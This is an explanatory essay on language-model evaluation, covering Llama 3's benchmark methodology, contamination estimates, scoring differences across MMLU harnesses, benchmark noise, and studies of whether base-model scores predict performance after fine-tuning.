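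The measure changes smoothly as a model improves, but it doesn't show whether an answer works. Yu and colleagues point out that two edits to a program can get similar scores even when a one-character difference makes one pass its tests and the other fail. The measure also gives no credit for a correct solution that differs from the reference solution.

### How Meta tested Llama 3

Meta tested the Llama 3 base models on benchmarks in eight categories: commonsense reasoning, knowledge, reading comprehension, mathematics and reasoning, long texts, code, adversarial tests, and broad collections such as MMLU. It also ran the tests on rival models where it could. When a rival's developer had published a higher score from a comparable or stricter test, Meta used that score instead.

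Llama 3 8B beat its competitors in nearly every category. Llama 3 70B scored well above Llama 2 70B on most tests, but not on commonsense reasoning, where Meta thought the tests had probably become too easy to separate the two models.

The adversarial tests contain questions written to trip models up. The Llama 3 models did substantially worse on these than on the ordinary versions in mathematics and question answering, but no worse at recognising paraphrases. Post-training made little difference to this pattern.

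#### Robustness on MMLU

Meta also changed the form of MMLU in four ways to see whether the scores depended on it:

- It varied the correct letters in four worked examples. They could all be A, all be different, or come from only two letters.
- It replaced the labels A to D with numbers, common symbols such as $ and &, or rare characters such as œ and §.
- It moved the answers around, for example by swapping C and D in every question.
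- It tried five wordings of the prompt, some of which asserted that the model was an expert or told it to choose the best answer.

The scores hardly moved, and those of the 405-billion-parameter model were the steadiest. This is good evidence that Llama 3 was not relying on a particular letter or phrase to answer MMLU questions. But in all four variations, the prompt still listed the options with labels. None of them tested the change from letters to full answers, which lowered the April 8-billion-parameter model's score on ARC-Challenge by 18 points.

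Meta had the instruct models write out their answers to MMLU questions, which it did not do for the base models. The difference between a published instruct score and a published base score can therefore reflect the change in test method as well as the effect of post-training.

#### Confidence intervals

Meta published a margin of error with many of its scores. The questions in a benchmark are a sample of all the questions its makers could have asked, and a different sample would have produced a slightly different score. For a score S on N questions, the 95% confidence interval extends on either side by

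1.96 × √(S(1 − S)/N)

With S = 0.8 and N = 1,000, the fraction is 0.16/1,000, its square root is 0.0126, and the margin is 0.025, or about 2.5 percentage points. A reported score of 80% therefore represents a range of 77.5% to 82.5%. The margin is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of questions. An 80% average over all 14,042 MMLU questions would have a margin of 0.7 points. The 405-billion instruct model scored 82.0% on a C++ version of HumanEval, a small set of programming problems, with a margin of 5.9 points.

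*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* calls these intervals a lower bound on the real variation, because the choice of questions is only one source of it. The formula doesn't account for the worked examples, the prompt, the scoring rule or when the developer stopped training. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) tested the last 30 checkpoints of a one-billion-parameter model on the same ARC-Challenge questions and found scores spread over 1.7 points, although the model was nearly finished. Even when a benchmark has enough questions to make the interval narrow, another laboratory might therefore get a different score.

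#### No rivals to rerun

Meta could not run its own tests on any base model comparable to its largest one. Either the developer had not released the pre-trained model, or its API did not provide the log-probabilities that the tests need. The published scores for those models were also incomplete, so Meta left its 405-billion-parameter model out of the category averages. Meta's claim that this model was competitive with others of its class therefore depends on scores that competitors chose to publish, from test set-ups that Meta couldn't check.

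Meta had the same difficulty with the first Llama, when it had to copy scores for Google's PaLM and DeepMind's Chinchilla from their technical reports. Biderman and colleagues complain that the field has let "model developers grade their own homework". Outsiders can check the scores of a released base model, since anyone with enough hardware can compute every probability it assigns. Li and colleagues could test open base models with up to a trillion parameters, but outsiders still cannot test the base models behind closed chatbots.

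### Contamination

A high score can also result from contamination, which is the presence of test material, or text close to it, in the training data. This can happen because benchmarks circulate on the web and pre-training data includes much of the web.

Meta looked for it by searching the pre-training text for runs of eight consecutive tokens, called 8-grams, that also occur in test questions. It counted a question as contaminated if a large enough share of its tokens belonged to such runs. It then compared the score on the whole benchmark with the score on the clean questions alone:

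estimated gain = score on all questions − score on clean questions

For each benchmark, Meta set the threshold for a "large enough" share at the value that produced the largest statistically significant gain across the three model sizes.

| Benchmark | Questions flagged (%) | Estimated gain, 8B (points) | 70B | 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard | 95 | 26.0 | 36.0 | 41.0 |
| HellaSwag | 85 | 14.8 | 14.8 | 14.3 |
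| PIQA | 55 | 8.5 | 7.9 | 8.1 |
| Natural Questions | 52 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| GSM8K | 41 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.3 |
| MMLU | No usable estimate | – | – | – |

HellaSwag, in which a model chooses the most sensible continuation of a short passage, is a worrying case. 85% of its questions were flagged, and the estimated gain for the 8-billion-parameter model was 14.8 points. That gain equals the share of questions flagged times the difference between the flagged and clean scores, so the model scored about 17 points higher on the flagged questions than on the clean ones.

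Memorization may not explain all of that difference. Questions made of common phrases are more likely to match something on the web, and they may also be easier. Choosing the threshold that gives the largest gain also raises the estimate. For BIG-Bench Hard, only 5% of the questions remained in the clean set. The figures are a reason to distrust a HellaSwag score, but subtracting 15 points from it would not reliably give the true score.

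Overlap with training data doesn't always raise scores much. Meta flagged 52% of Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, as overlapping, but found a gain of only 0.8 to 1.6 points. An eight-token match can cover the wording of a question without the answer appearing nearby.

The method failed for MMLU because, even at strict thresholds, it flagged so much of the test that too little remained for a comparison. Meta suggested that other detection methods might be needed. The most quoted benchmark for Llama 3 is therefore one of those for which Meta couldn't say how much contamination had raised scores. Outsiders can't repeat the search because Meta released the weights without the training text.

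A separate experiment gives more direct evidence of the effect of such exposure. Near the end of pre-training, Meta added the training sets of two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH, which contain problems similar to the test questions but not the questions themselves. The 8-billion-parameter model improved by 24.0% on GSM8K and 6.4% on MATH, while the 405-billion-parameter model barely changed. Meta left such training sets out of the equivalent phase for the released models. A developer that included them could greatly raise a small model's scores on these tests without a comparable improvement elsewhere.

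### The same model with three MMLU scores

In 2023, users of Hugging Face's leaderboard noticed that the first LLaMA had a far lower MMLU score there than in Meta's paper. Hugging Face investigated by running several models through three programs with the same MMLU questions. Two were Stanford's HELM and the code from the Berkeley team that created the test. The leaderboard used the third, the Evaluation Harness, which Biderman and colleagues maintain.

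| Base model | Original code (%) | HELM (%) | Harness, January 2023 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA 30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
| Falcon 40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |

The prompts differed only slightly. The Harness left out a line naming the subject and put the word "Choices:" before the options. The programs differed more in what they counted as an answer. The original code compared the probabilities of the four letters. HELM checked whether the model's most probable next token was the right letter, so any other token, such as "Zygote", was marked wrong. The Harness compared the probabilities of whole answers, including both the letter and the text after it.

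On the Harness, the strong models lost up to 15 points and the weakest one gained seven, which fits the pattern for letters and full answers on ARC-Challenge. Falcon 40B was four points ahead of LLaMA 65B on the leaderboard but eight points behind in the original code, so a company choosing between them by MMLU score would have picked a different model depending on the program. By Meta's formula, the margin of error on LLaMA 65B's score is less than one point. The two programs measured different things under the name MMLU, and neither score was a mistake.

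The Harness team soon changed its code to match the original, and Hugging Face reran the leaderboard. Hugging Face was unsure which method was best. Comparing only the four letters gave the highest scores on average, but it may help weak models too much because it rules out every other reply.

Evaluators still disagree on a smaller point, which is how to average MMLU scores. They can average over all the questions, or score each of the 57 subjects and average those scores. If a model gets 60% on a subject with 1,500 questions and 90% on one with 100, its average is 62% over questions and 75% over subjects. Biderman and colleagues call the average over questions the correct one and warn that the choice can shift results by several points. Gu and colleagues follow Meta in averaging over subjects because it better reflects the range of fields, and they found that the choice usually makes little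 difference. Either method is defensible as long as evaluators state which one they used.

Developers also had reasons to choose a method that made their models look good. In *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024), Stanford CRFM complained that developers were reporting scores from non-standard prompts, which made the scores hard to compare. So it ran models with one simple set of prompts and published every prompt and prediction.

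### Standards, signal and noise

OLMES was an attempt to set all these choices in advance. It specifies the exact prompts, the five examples, the normalisation for each test and the method of averaging. It runs each test with letters and with full answers, and keeps the better result. Small and large models can then appear in the same table, each scored in the format where it does better. Two numbers in one column may come from different formats, and Gu and colleagues mark which format each one uses.

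A standard makes scores repeatable, but repeatable scores can still be useless for telling models apart. Heineman and colleagues, who follow OLMES for many of their tests, measure how useful a benchmark is with two quantities:

signal = (highest score − lowest score) / mean score, across a group of similar-sized models

noise = standard deviation / mean score, across the last checkpoints of one model

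A benchmark's signal-to-noise ratio is its signal divided by its noise. If a group of models scores between 40% and 60% with a mean of 50%, the signal is 20/50, or 0.4. If a single model's score varies by one percentage point around 50%, the noise is 1/50, or 0.02, and the ratio is 20.

The signal-to-noise ratio matters because developers choose training data by experimenting on small models. They train one small model on each candidate collection of text, then train the large model on the collection that gave the best results. Heineman and colleagues measured how often two collections ranked in the same order for small models as for large ones. The rankings agreed more often on benchmarks with a high ratio, while signal or noise alone predicted agreement poorly.

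More questions did not always help. For MMLU, the 16 subjects with the highest ratios gave more reliable decisions than all 57 together. Faulty questions may be part of the reason. Other researchers had found wrong labels or similar errors in at least 5% of the questions in 20 subjects, and ten of those subjects were among the 20 with the lowest ratios.

Changing the measure had a larger effect. When Heineman and colleagues replaced the usual pass-or-fail marking with bits per byte, the ratio rose from 1.2 to 7.0 on GSM8K and from 2.0 to 41.8 on MBPP, a set of short programming tasks. Small models' pass-or-fail scores correctly predicted the better of two collections for GSM8K 46% of the time, slightly worse than chance. Their bits-per-byte scores did so 77% of the time.

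The most recent work, *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026), tests the whole set-up by comparing combinations of existing scoring methods. Its opening example scores six Norwegian models under two reasonable set-ups. The models have two billion parameters each and differ only in their training text. One set-up uses full answers and counts the share of questions right, while the other uses letters and records the probability of the right answer. The two set-ups disagree on the order of 12 of the 15 possible pairs of models, and the model that comes top under one comes bottom under the other.

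One study judged evaluation set-ups by whether their scores rose during training, were clearly above chance, and ranked models consistently from one checkpoint to the next. It then compared pairs of set-ups that differed in a single choice and counted how often each option won, using 26 small models in four European languages and three larger models with seven to nine billion parameters.

| Choice | Comparisons won, 2B models (%) | Comparisons won, 7B to 9B models (%) |
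|---|---|---|
| Record the probability of the right answer | 93 | 63 |
| Count the share of questions right | 6 | 37 |
| Full answers | 76 | 61 |
| Letters | 20 | 38 |

Including five worked examples works better than including none at both sizes, and using several prompt wordings works better than using one. The best option for the other choices depends on the model. Answer letters and plain accuracy become more informative as models grow, which agrees with what Gu and colleagues saw in OLMo. Qian and colleagues consider the results for larger models suggestive at most, because there were only three and they differed in architecture, data and length of training.

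They also could not independently check which set-up was right. A test's scores can rise smoothly, beat chance and rank models consistently even if the test measures something narrow, such as knowledge of school science, that matters little to the person choosing the model.

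## How well base-model scores predict results after fine-tuning

A law firm that wants to build an assistant on open weights needs to know which model will be best at legal work after training on legal documents, and has little interest in how well a base model answers school science questions. Fine-tuning every candidate would show which is best, but each trial takes money and staff time. Most builders instead look at published base scores and assume that the models will rank in roughly the same order after fine-tuning.

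Researchers have tested several times since 2025 whether base-model scores predict results after fine-tuning, by fine-tuning groups of base models and comparing their rankings before and after. Some base scores predicted the final order worse than chance, and others predicted it almost perfectly.

### The ranking task

Li and colleagues state the problem formally. Take some base models θ₁ to θₙ and a task T, such as giving medical advice. PostTrain(θ, T) is the model that results when someone post-trains θ for that task, and G is that model's score on the task. The aim is to find a score S, computed on the base model alone, such that for any two models

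S(θᵢ, T) > S(θⱼ, T) ⟹ G(PostTrain(θᵢ, T)) > G(PostTrain(θⱼ, T))

Nobody has found a score that gets every pair right, so studies measure how close a score comes. The simplest measure is pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs that the score puts in the right order. A coin toss gets 50%. Pearson's correlation r is 1 when the scores before and after fall on a rising straight line and 0 when they have no linear relation. Spearman's ρ is the same calculation on ranks. Without ties, it equals

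ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

where dᵢ is the difference between model i's two ranks. With ten models, swapping one pair of neighbours gives ρ = 1 − 12/990, or 0.988. Swapping the best model with the worst brings it down to 0.02, even though the other eight are all in the right place.

PostTrain conceals a difficulty. The definition assumes one fixed training procedure for every model, whereas in practice each developer has its own.

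### Perplexity among models of one size

Developers usually follow pre-training by watching perplexity, which turns the loss L over n tokens into a more readable number:

perplexity = exp(L/n)

A perplexity of 10 means the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely tokens. Larger models tend to have lower perplexity and to do better after fine-tuning, so perplexity is a good predictor of fine-tuned results when the candidates differ in size.

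Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, tested whether scores from before fine-tuning predict which of two models of the same size will do better afterwards. They trained a one-billion-parameter model on a further 100 billion tokens in 50 different ways, varying the mix of sources, the filtering and the training objective. Some variants were trained to predict the next token, some to fill in hidden stretches of text, and some to do both. The researchers then fine-tuned every variant on three kinds of task and checked the predictions for all 1,225 possible pairs.

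| Score before fine-tuning | Pairs right, commonsense (%) | Pairs right, answering from documents (%) | Pairs right, answering from memory (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary perplexity | 33.2 | 38.0 | 35.4 |
| Perplexity on hidden stretches of text | 70.3 | 62.2 | 60.9 |
| Few-shot commonsense | 57.3 | 56.9 | 52.5 |
| Few-shot answering from documents | 69.6 | 76.6 | 70.4 |
| Few-shot answering from memory | 43.7 | 44.7 | 46.7 |

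Choosing the model with the lower ordinary perplexity was wrong in 62% to 67% of pairs. An uninformative score would be wrong about half the time, so perplexity was related to the results, but in the opposite direction from the expected one. The likely reason is the choice of variants. Ordinary perplexity measures next-token prediction, so it favours models trained only on that task, while earlier research had found that training models to fill in hidden text prepares them well for fine-tuning. The result does not show that high perplexity is a good sign in general.

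A base-model test can look just like the final task and still predict results on it poorly. In the bottom row, a few-shot test of answering from memory predicted results on that same task after fine-tuning slightly worse than chance, while a test with documents in the prompt got 70% of the pairs right.

Zeng and colleagues did better by training a small classifier on all five scores together, which got 73% to 75% of pairs right. Training such a classifier requires first fine-tuning about 30 models and recording the results. It did little better than chance on the fifth of pairs whose fine-tuned scores were closest, but was right about 90% of the time on the fifth whose scores were furthest apart. A developer using it would have had to keep its seven or eight top-ranked models to be sure of including the best one.

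The 1,225 pairs make the study look larger than it is. They come from only 50 models, all with the same ancestor.

### Which benchmarks carry over

Most builders don't look at perplexity at all. They look at benchmarks, and some of these hold up much better than others through fine-tuning.

In *The Magic Correlations*, Fan, Paparas and colleagues (2026) trained models of two sizes, 240 million and one billion parameters, on nine mixtures of web text, code and reference material. They fine-tuned all of them on the same collection of instructions and ran 20 benchmarks before and after. For each benchmark, they correlated the nine scores before fine-tuning with the nine after it. These correlations averaged about 0.5 for the smaller models and 0.6 for the larger ones.

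Scores on science and commonsense tests best predicted results after fine-tuning, with average correlations above 0.5 at both model sizes. The worst predictors were WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and MultiRC, a reading test whose questions draw on several sentences. Their correlations were below 0.3 at both sizes. Two other language tests, WinoGrande and MNLI, had negative correlations among the smaller models (−0.31 and −0.34), so mixtures that scored higher before fine-tuning tended to score lower after it.

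Fan and colleagues think instruction training reorganises how models handle fine points of language. Noise could produce the same pattern. If R₁ and R₂ are the shares of the variation in scores, before and after, that reflect real differences between the models, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(R₁ × R₂)

If only 30% of the variation in scores on a hard test reflects real differences between models, both before and after fine-tuning, the observed correlation will be about 0.3 even if fine-tuning preserves the true order perfectly. Small models often score near chance on tests like WiC, so there may have been little real order to preserve. Either way, WiC is a poor basis for choosing between small base models.

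A high correlation between scores before and after fine-tuning can also mislead. HellaSwag and PIQA are among the benchmarks that Fan and colleagues recommend as early indicators, but both overlapped heavily with Llama 3's training text in Meta's contamination check. A model that has memorised answers may well still reproduce them after fine-tuning. Its base score would then predict its fine-tuned score, but neither would be a good measure of how the model handles new questions.

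Nine mixtures are also very few for judging a single benchmark. By a standard approximation, a correlation of 0.6 from nine points has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.1 to 0.9. Averages over groups of benchmarks are more reliable than the correlation for any single one.

The study suggests that experiments on small models can mislead developers choosing training data for larger ones. Compared with ordinary web text, web pages strictly filtered for educational content raised accuracy on natural-language inference (judging whether one sentence follows from another) by 5.0 points at 240 million parameters but lowered it by 4.4 points at one billion. Raising the score on one commonsense test also often lowered scores on the others, so a rise on HellaSwag alone is poor evidence of better common sense.

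### More pre-training, worse fine-tuning

A base model with higher scores can do worse after fine-tuning. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) shows this most directly, by comparing checkpoints of OLMo-1B, a fully public model with one billion parameters, after the same instruction training. The base model improved on every test as pre-training continued. After instruction training, however, the checkpoint from 3 trillion tokens did up to 3% worse at following instructions than the one from 2.3 trillion, and about 2% worse on ARC. It performed at the level of a checkpoint with half as much pre-training.

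So any benchmark that simply improves along with the base model will put those two checkpoints in the wrong order.

Springer and colleagues trace the problem to sensitivity. They added random noise of a fixed size to the weights of small models and measured how much worse the models then predicted ordinary web text. The longer a model had trained, the more damage the same noise did. The loss after any change to the weights is the sum of two parts:

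loss after the change = loss of the base model + damage from the change

With more pre-training, the base model's error falls more and more slowly, while the damage from fine-tuning keeps growing. At some point the damage grows faster than the base model improves, and the total error starts to rise. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate (the size of the training steps) produced the same U-shaped curve. Smaller steps do less damage, but they also limit what the model can learn from fine-tuning.

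The OLMo result is confounded because all its checkpoints came from one training run with a falling learning rate, so later checkpoints differed in learning rate as well as number of tokens. The researchers removed this confounder by training models of 15 to 90 million parameters from scratch and bringing the learning rate down to zero for each, and the decline remained. But those models are tiny, and OLMo-7B showed no decline at up to 3 trillion tokens.

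OLMo-1B began to perform worse after fine-tuning when it was pretrained on more than about 2,500 tokens per parameter, while OLMo-7B showed no such decline at a little over 400. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 had about 1,900 tokens per parameter, and the 405-billion-parameter model had fewer than 40. The experiments don't establish that this ratio is what matters. If it is, the larger Llama model is far below the level where problems appeared, and the smaller one is in an untested range.

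### Recognising a better answer

All the base-model tests so far require only a short answer or a probability. Many products have to write a page of advice, and multiple-choice scores are a poor predictor of how well a model does that. Li and colleagues compared base models' scores on MMLU and similar tests with their post-trained versions' scores on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with detailed marking criteria, and found only a weak correlation.

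A base model can't yet write a good medical answer on request, so they tested whether it can recognise one. Their method, called RuDE, uses 28,683 pairs of answers to prompts about medicine, law and finance, complicated instructions, and creative writing. They made each pair in four steps:

1. Gemini 3 Pro wrote an answer to a prompt that came with a list of criteria.
2. GPT-4.1 checked the answer against every criterion, and Gemini revised it until it met them all.
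3. Gemini wrote a second answer of about the same length that broke a chosen number of criteria, from one to five, and met the rest. GPT-4.1 checked this too.
4. The researchers put the two answers in random order, labelled them A and B, and gave them to the base model.

In one prompt, an emergency doctor asks what has changed in the cardiac arrest guidelines. The good answer explains that vasopressin is no longer recommended as a substitute for epinephrine. A bad answer might recommend vasopressin alone but be just as good in every other respect.

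For a prompt x with a better answer y⁺ and a worse one y⁻, the RuDE score is

S = share of pairs for which log p(y⁺ | x) > log p(y⁻ | x)

The reasoning comes from direct preference optimisation. This training has to change a base model less if the model already assigns a higher probability to the better answer than to the worse one.

Li and colleagues ran the test on 16 base models with 4 billion to 1 trillion parameters. On AdvancedIF, the set with complicated instructions, the base models' scores had a correlation of 0.91 with the scores of their post-trained versions. DeepSeek V3.1 did best, picking the better AdvancedIF answer 93.1% of the time when the worse one broke five criteria and 70.1% of the time when it broke only one. People who checked 100 of the answer pairs agreed with the labels 92% of the time.

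The description of the experiment doesn't quite match the formula. The formula compares the probabilities of two texts, which any base model can supply. In the experiment, the prompt gave two worked examples and then both answers, and the model had to choose A or B. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 41.4% across the four sets, below the 50% expected from guessing. A natural explanation is that it sometimes failed to give a readable choice and the researchers counted those failures as wrong. If so, the score partly measures whether a base model can keep to a format, a problem the method was supposed to avoid.

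The result also depends on how the pairs are made. When the researchers paired the best and worst of 32 ordinary answers by GPT-5, GPT-5 picked the better one only 27.1% of the time. When they had a model rewrite one passage of a good answer, base models with 30 billion and 235 billion parameters scored almost the same (79.2% and 80.6%), because the edited passages didn't blend in with the surrounding text. The final method separates models better than either of these. But the two base models from these trials are also among the 16 in the main test, so it would be worth repeating the study on models that weren't used to design the method.

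In a smaller experiment closer to the formal task, Li and colleagues trained three base models by reinforcement learning on HealthBench, using the same method for each. Qwen3-4B overtook Qwen2.5-7B despite having little more than half as many parameters, and Qwen2.5-14B beat both. The models' RuDE scores on the medical pairs were already in that order before training, at 63.6% for Qwen2.5-14B, 53.9% for Qwen3-4B and 40.7% for Qwen2.5-7B. Ranking the models by size would have reversed the last two, but anyone who knew that Qwen3 is the newer generation might have guessed the correct order.

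Li and colleagues accept that a model could be good at judging answers and bad at writing them. They treat a high score as necessary but not sufficient for good post-training results.

### Starting from a half-finished job

The performance of coding agents is harder to predict because most base models can't operate the tools. When Yu and colleagues ran six base models on SWE-bench Verified from start to finish, five fixed nothing. The sixth, Qwen 3.5, fixed 20.2% of the bugs, but its post-trained version ranked fourth among the six post-trained models.

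The researchers get round this by having a finished agent do most of the work. A strong model such as GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5 solves a coding task while software records every step. The researchers then replay the record and find the first change to the code after which the task's tests pass:

T* = min{T : V(P_T) = 1}

Here P_T stands for all the changes up to step T, and V is 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail. The base model gets the whole record before this decisive step. One evaluation measures the probability the model assigns to the edit that worked, in bits per byte. Another has the model choose between that edit and three that failed the tests. In the third, the model writes up to 32 continuations of its own and passes if any of them fixes the bug.

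Yu and colleagues compared how well these tests and ordinary coding benchmarks, run on ten base models, predicted the published scores of the post-trained versions. Where they found no published score, they ran the evaluation themselves. The new tests in this table use tasks from DeepSWE, a separate coding benchmark.

| Score on the base model | ρ with SWE-bench Verified | ρ with Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
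|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (write a short function) | −0.394 | −0.571 |
| MBPP (short programming tasks) | 0.091 | 0.036 |
| CRUXEval-O (predict a program's output) | 0.758 | 0.523 |
| RepoBench (complete code using other files) | 0.830 | 0.505 |
| Probability of the edit that worked | 0.964 | 0.833 |
| Choice among four edits | 0.867 | 0.796 |
| Any of 32 attempts passes | 0.951 | 0.930 |

Base models' scores on HumanEval, a well-known coding benchmark, predicted their results after fine-tuning no better than chance. The correlation was negative (−0.394), but with ten models that is too weak to show that high scores are a bad sign. Part of the problem is that the base models' scores were close together. On MBPP, all ten scored between 67% and 86%, while their post-trained versions ranged from 39% to 81% on SWE-bench Verified.

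The new tests look much better, though the highest correlations call for some caution. The best, 0.988, comes from tasks in SWE-bench Verified itself with 8 or 16 attempts. With 32 attempts it falls to 0.906, because the strongest models' scores bunch together near the top. A developer choosing a base model wouldn't know in advance which number of attempts would work best.

The fine-tuned scores being predicted are also uncertain. On SWE-bench Verified, the post-trained versions of Kimi K2, Nemotron 3 Ultra and Qwen 3.5 scored 71.3%, 70.7% and 69.2%. The benchmark has 500 tasks, so by Meta's formula each score has a margin of about four points, and the true order of the three could easily be different. A predictor that swaps two of them may therefore be correct, and the difference between 0.951 and 0.964 doesn't show that one predictor is better than another.

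Models rank differently after fine-tuning depending on the benchmark, so a base model that is a good start for one kind of agent can be a poor start for another. Of ten models, Kimi K2 ranks fourth on SWE-bench Verified but eighth on Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, while Gemma 4 ranks ninth on SWE-bench Verified and sixth on Terminal-Bench.

### Other reasons for a high correlation

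Yu and colleagues' results for APTBench, an older test for base models, raise doubts about how to read all these correlations. They audited 1,682 of its software questions with automated help and judged 43% invalid. One question offered the same sentence as options A and C but accepted only A. The average APTBench software score still predicted the ten models' ranking with ρ = 0.879. Another APTBench score, which measures how many words a model's output shares with a reference answer on research tasks in Chinese, reached 0.988, as high as the best of the new coding tests.

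Word overlap in Chinese probably doesn't measure the ability to fix software bugs. The highest of the 21 APTBench figures will be partly due to luck. The more important reason is probably that some base models are stronger than others at nearly everything, so most tests that can separate them produce a similar order.

Size is the obvious common cause. A larger model tends to do better on base tests and also after fine-tuning, even if the base test has nothing else to do with the final task. Let x be the base score, y the fine-tuned score and z the logarithm of the model's size. The correlation that remains after allowing for size is

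r(x, y given z) = (r(x, y) − r(x, z) × r(y, z)) / √((1 − r(x, z)²) × (1 − r(y, z)²))

Suppose, with invented numbers, that size has a correlation of 0.9 with each score and that the scores have a correlation of 0.91 with each other. The formula gives (0.91 − 0.81)/0.19, a moderate correlation of about 0.53 after controlling for size. If the scores had a correlation of 0.81 with each other, the result would be zero.

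Model size can't fully explain why some base-model scores predict results after fine-tuning. MMLU scores also rise with size, but they predicted HealthBench results poorly. The post-trained version of Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters, scored only two points higher on SWE-bench Verified than the 35-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5.

The developer is another shared cause of good scores before and after fine-tuning. A laboratory that prepares its pre-training text well probably has a good post-training team too. Most of the comparisons by Li and by Yu use post-trained models from many developers, each with its own recipe, so a good base score may partly predict which company will do the post-training. That is little help to a law firm that will do its own fine-tuning. Yu and colleagues also had to choose which releases to compare, and paired the Kimi K2 base model with a later reasoning version.

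Yu and colleagues fine-tuned three base models themselves, using the same data and 16.8 billion training tokens for each. The models' order after fine-tuning matched their order on both the published scores and the new tests. This is encouraging, as is the reinforcement learning experiment with three Qwen models, but a random ranking of three models has a one in six chance of being right. The agreement was weaker for some of the tests that Yu and colleagues built from other coding tasks.

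The small number of models also makes it hard to say which test is best. Scores for choosing among four edits have a Pearson correlation of 0.915 with SWE-bench Verified scores, compared with 0.814 for CRUXEval-O. By the same approximation as before, the 95% intervals for ten models are about 0.67 to 0.98 and 0.38 to 0.95, respectively. Yu and colleagues publish no intervals and call their coefficients indicative.

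The studies by Zeng and by Fan avoid both common causes, because they compare models of one size and give them the same fine-tuning. Their results are much weaker, with about three-quarters of pairs ranked correctly at best and average correlations of 0.5 to 0.6. This test is a little unfair to base scores, since models that differ only in their training text or objective are closer together and harder to rank. But same-size comparisons are more useful to a builder limited to one size of model, because few people need base scores to choose between models as different as Gemma 3 4B and DeepSeek V3.1, even though the scores can separate them.

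### Order and level

A correlation also doesn't measure how good the fine-tuned models will be. If every fine-tuned score were ten points higher, r and ρ would be the same.

The three base models that Yu and colleagues fine-tuned themselves show how much the recipe matters. All figures are for SWE-bench Verified.

| Base model | Same recipe for all (%) | Developer's own post-trained version (%) |
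|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 28.5 | 38.8 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 53.1 | 60.5 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 61.2 | 69.2 |

The models rank in the same order in both columns, but the developers' versions score seven to ten points higher. No test of the base weights could have predicted that gap, because both versions started from the same weights and differed only in later training and test set-up.

A line fitted through the ten models could be used to forecast an eleventh model's score on SWE-bench Verified. Even with the probability test, which has a Pearson correlation of 0.965 with that benchmark, the 95% range for a new model would be about nine points either way. With the test of choosing among four edits, it would be about 14. Both ranges assume that the new model resembles the first ten and that its developer uses a typical fine-tuning recipe.

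A buyer choosing between two models may need to know only which will perform better after fine-tuning. But a developer deciding whether to release a model's weights needs to know how capable the model could become, because someone might be able to train it to carry out a serious attack even if another model would be better at it.

None of these studies tests whether a base score predicts how safely the fine-tuned model will behave. Fan and colleagues list safety among the subjects they left out. RuDE has some criteria about refusals and disclaimers, but these count towards a general quality score.

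### Training every model before comparing

The most direct way to find out how a model will do after training is to train it. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt argue for this in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2024). Some models have seen far more material resembling a given test than others, so a higher score may reflect that exposure instead of greater ability. They propose giving every model the same training on the task before comparing them, a method called train-before-test.

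In Meta's experiment, training on the GSM8K training problems helped the smallest Llama 3 model far more than the largest, which shows how much such training can matter. If evaluators train two models on the same problems before comparing them, much of the advantage of having seen those problems earlier should disappear.

Train-before-test also fits the builder's question better than an ordinary base score, because it measures the model after some fine-tuning. But *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) warns that training the same base model on different sets of reasoning problems can produce substantially different scores, so the choice of set may change which model scores highest. Even a benchmark's official training set may not resemble its test questions, and in a field like clinical decision-making, experts would have to write the training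 examples at considerable expense. The paper proposes a version that uses reinforcement learning and needs no separate training set.

*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes how OLMo 2's developers post-trained their base model and tested the result to assess its "adaptation potential". They also set some benchmarks aside while making design decisions and ran them only on the finished model. Most of the gains held up on these benchmarks.

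The law firm could use base scores to rule out the clearly weaker models, since Zeng and colleagues found the scores fairly reliable for that purpose. It would do better to compare the remaining two or three by briefly fine-tuning each on the same sample of its own documents, with the same settings, and testing them on documents held back from training.

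## What a base model can do but its scores miss

A base model can fail a test for two reasons. It may lack the ability, or it may have the ability and not answer in the form the test requires. Elicitation is the effort a tester puts into getting a model to show what it can do, by prompting, sampling, tools or training. A test with little elicitation can miss a lot, so a base model's score is best read as a lower bound on its ability. (Lucky guesses and memorised answers are the exceptions, since they can push a score too high.)

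A crude formula separates the two causes:

score = A × F

Test scores show only the product A × F, where A is the share of questions for which the model could produce a good answer and F is the share of those for which it gives that answer in a usable form.

### DeepSeek V3 on LALA

*The LALA Benchmark* (Foster, McGillivray and colleagues, 2026) tests 17 models on 236 open-ended questions about language and literature. In one, a speaker says there is a ton of backstory and the other replies, "Drop the lore man." A full answer explains that the reply could mean either "tell me" or "spare me". Human experts marked each response against an ideal answer on a scale from 0 to 2. GPT-5.6 Sol marked a separate set of responses to reworded questions. The scores below are percentages of the maximum on the 222 questions common to both sets.

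| Marker and model family | Base version (%) | Post-trained version (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts, DeepSeek V3 | 2.7 | 40.5 |
| Human experts, Ministral 3 14B | 2.5 | 34.9 |
| Sol, DeepSeek V3 | 7.9 | 34.6 |
| Sol, Ministral 3 14B | 7.5 | 27.9 |

The choice of questions doesn't explain the gap, because the two DeepSeek models differ by 37.8 points under human marking, with a 95% interval of 33.1 to 43.0. Size doesn't explain it either, because the models in each pair are the same size. Unanswered questions don't account for it. Ministral's base model left 22 questions blank, but the base models still scored just 2.9% when Foster and colleagues counted only the questions that every model had answered.

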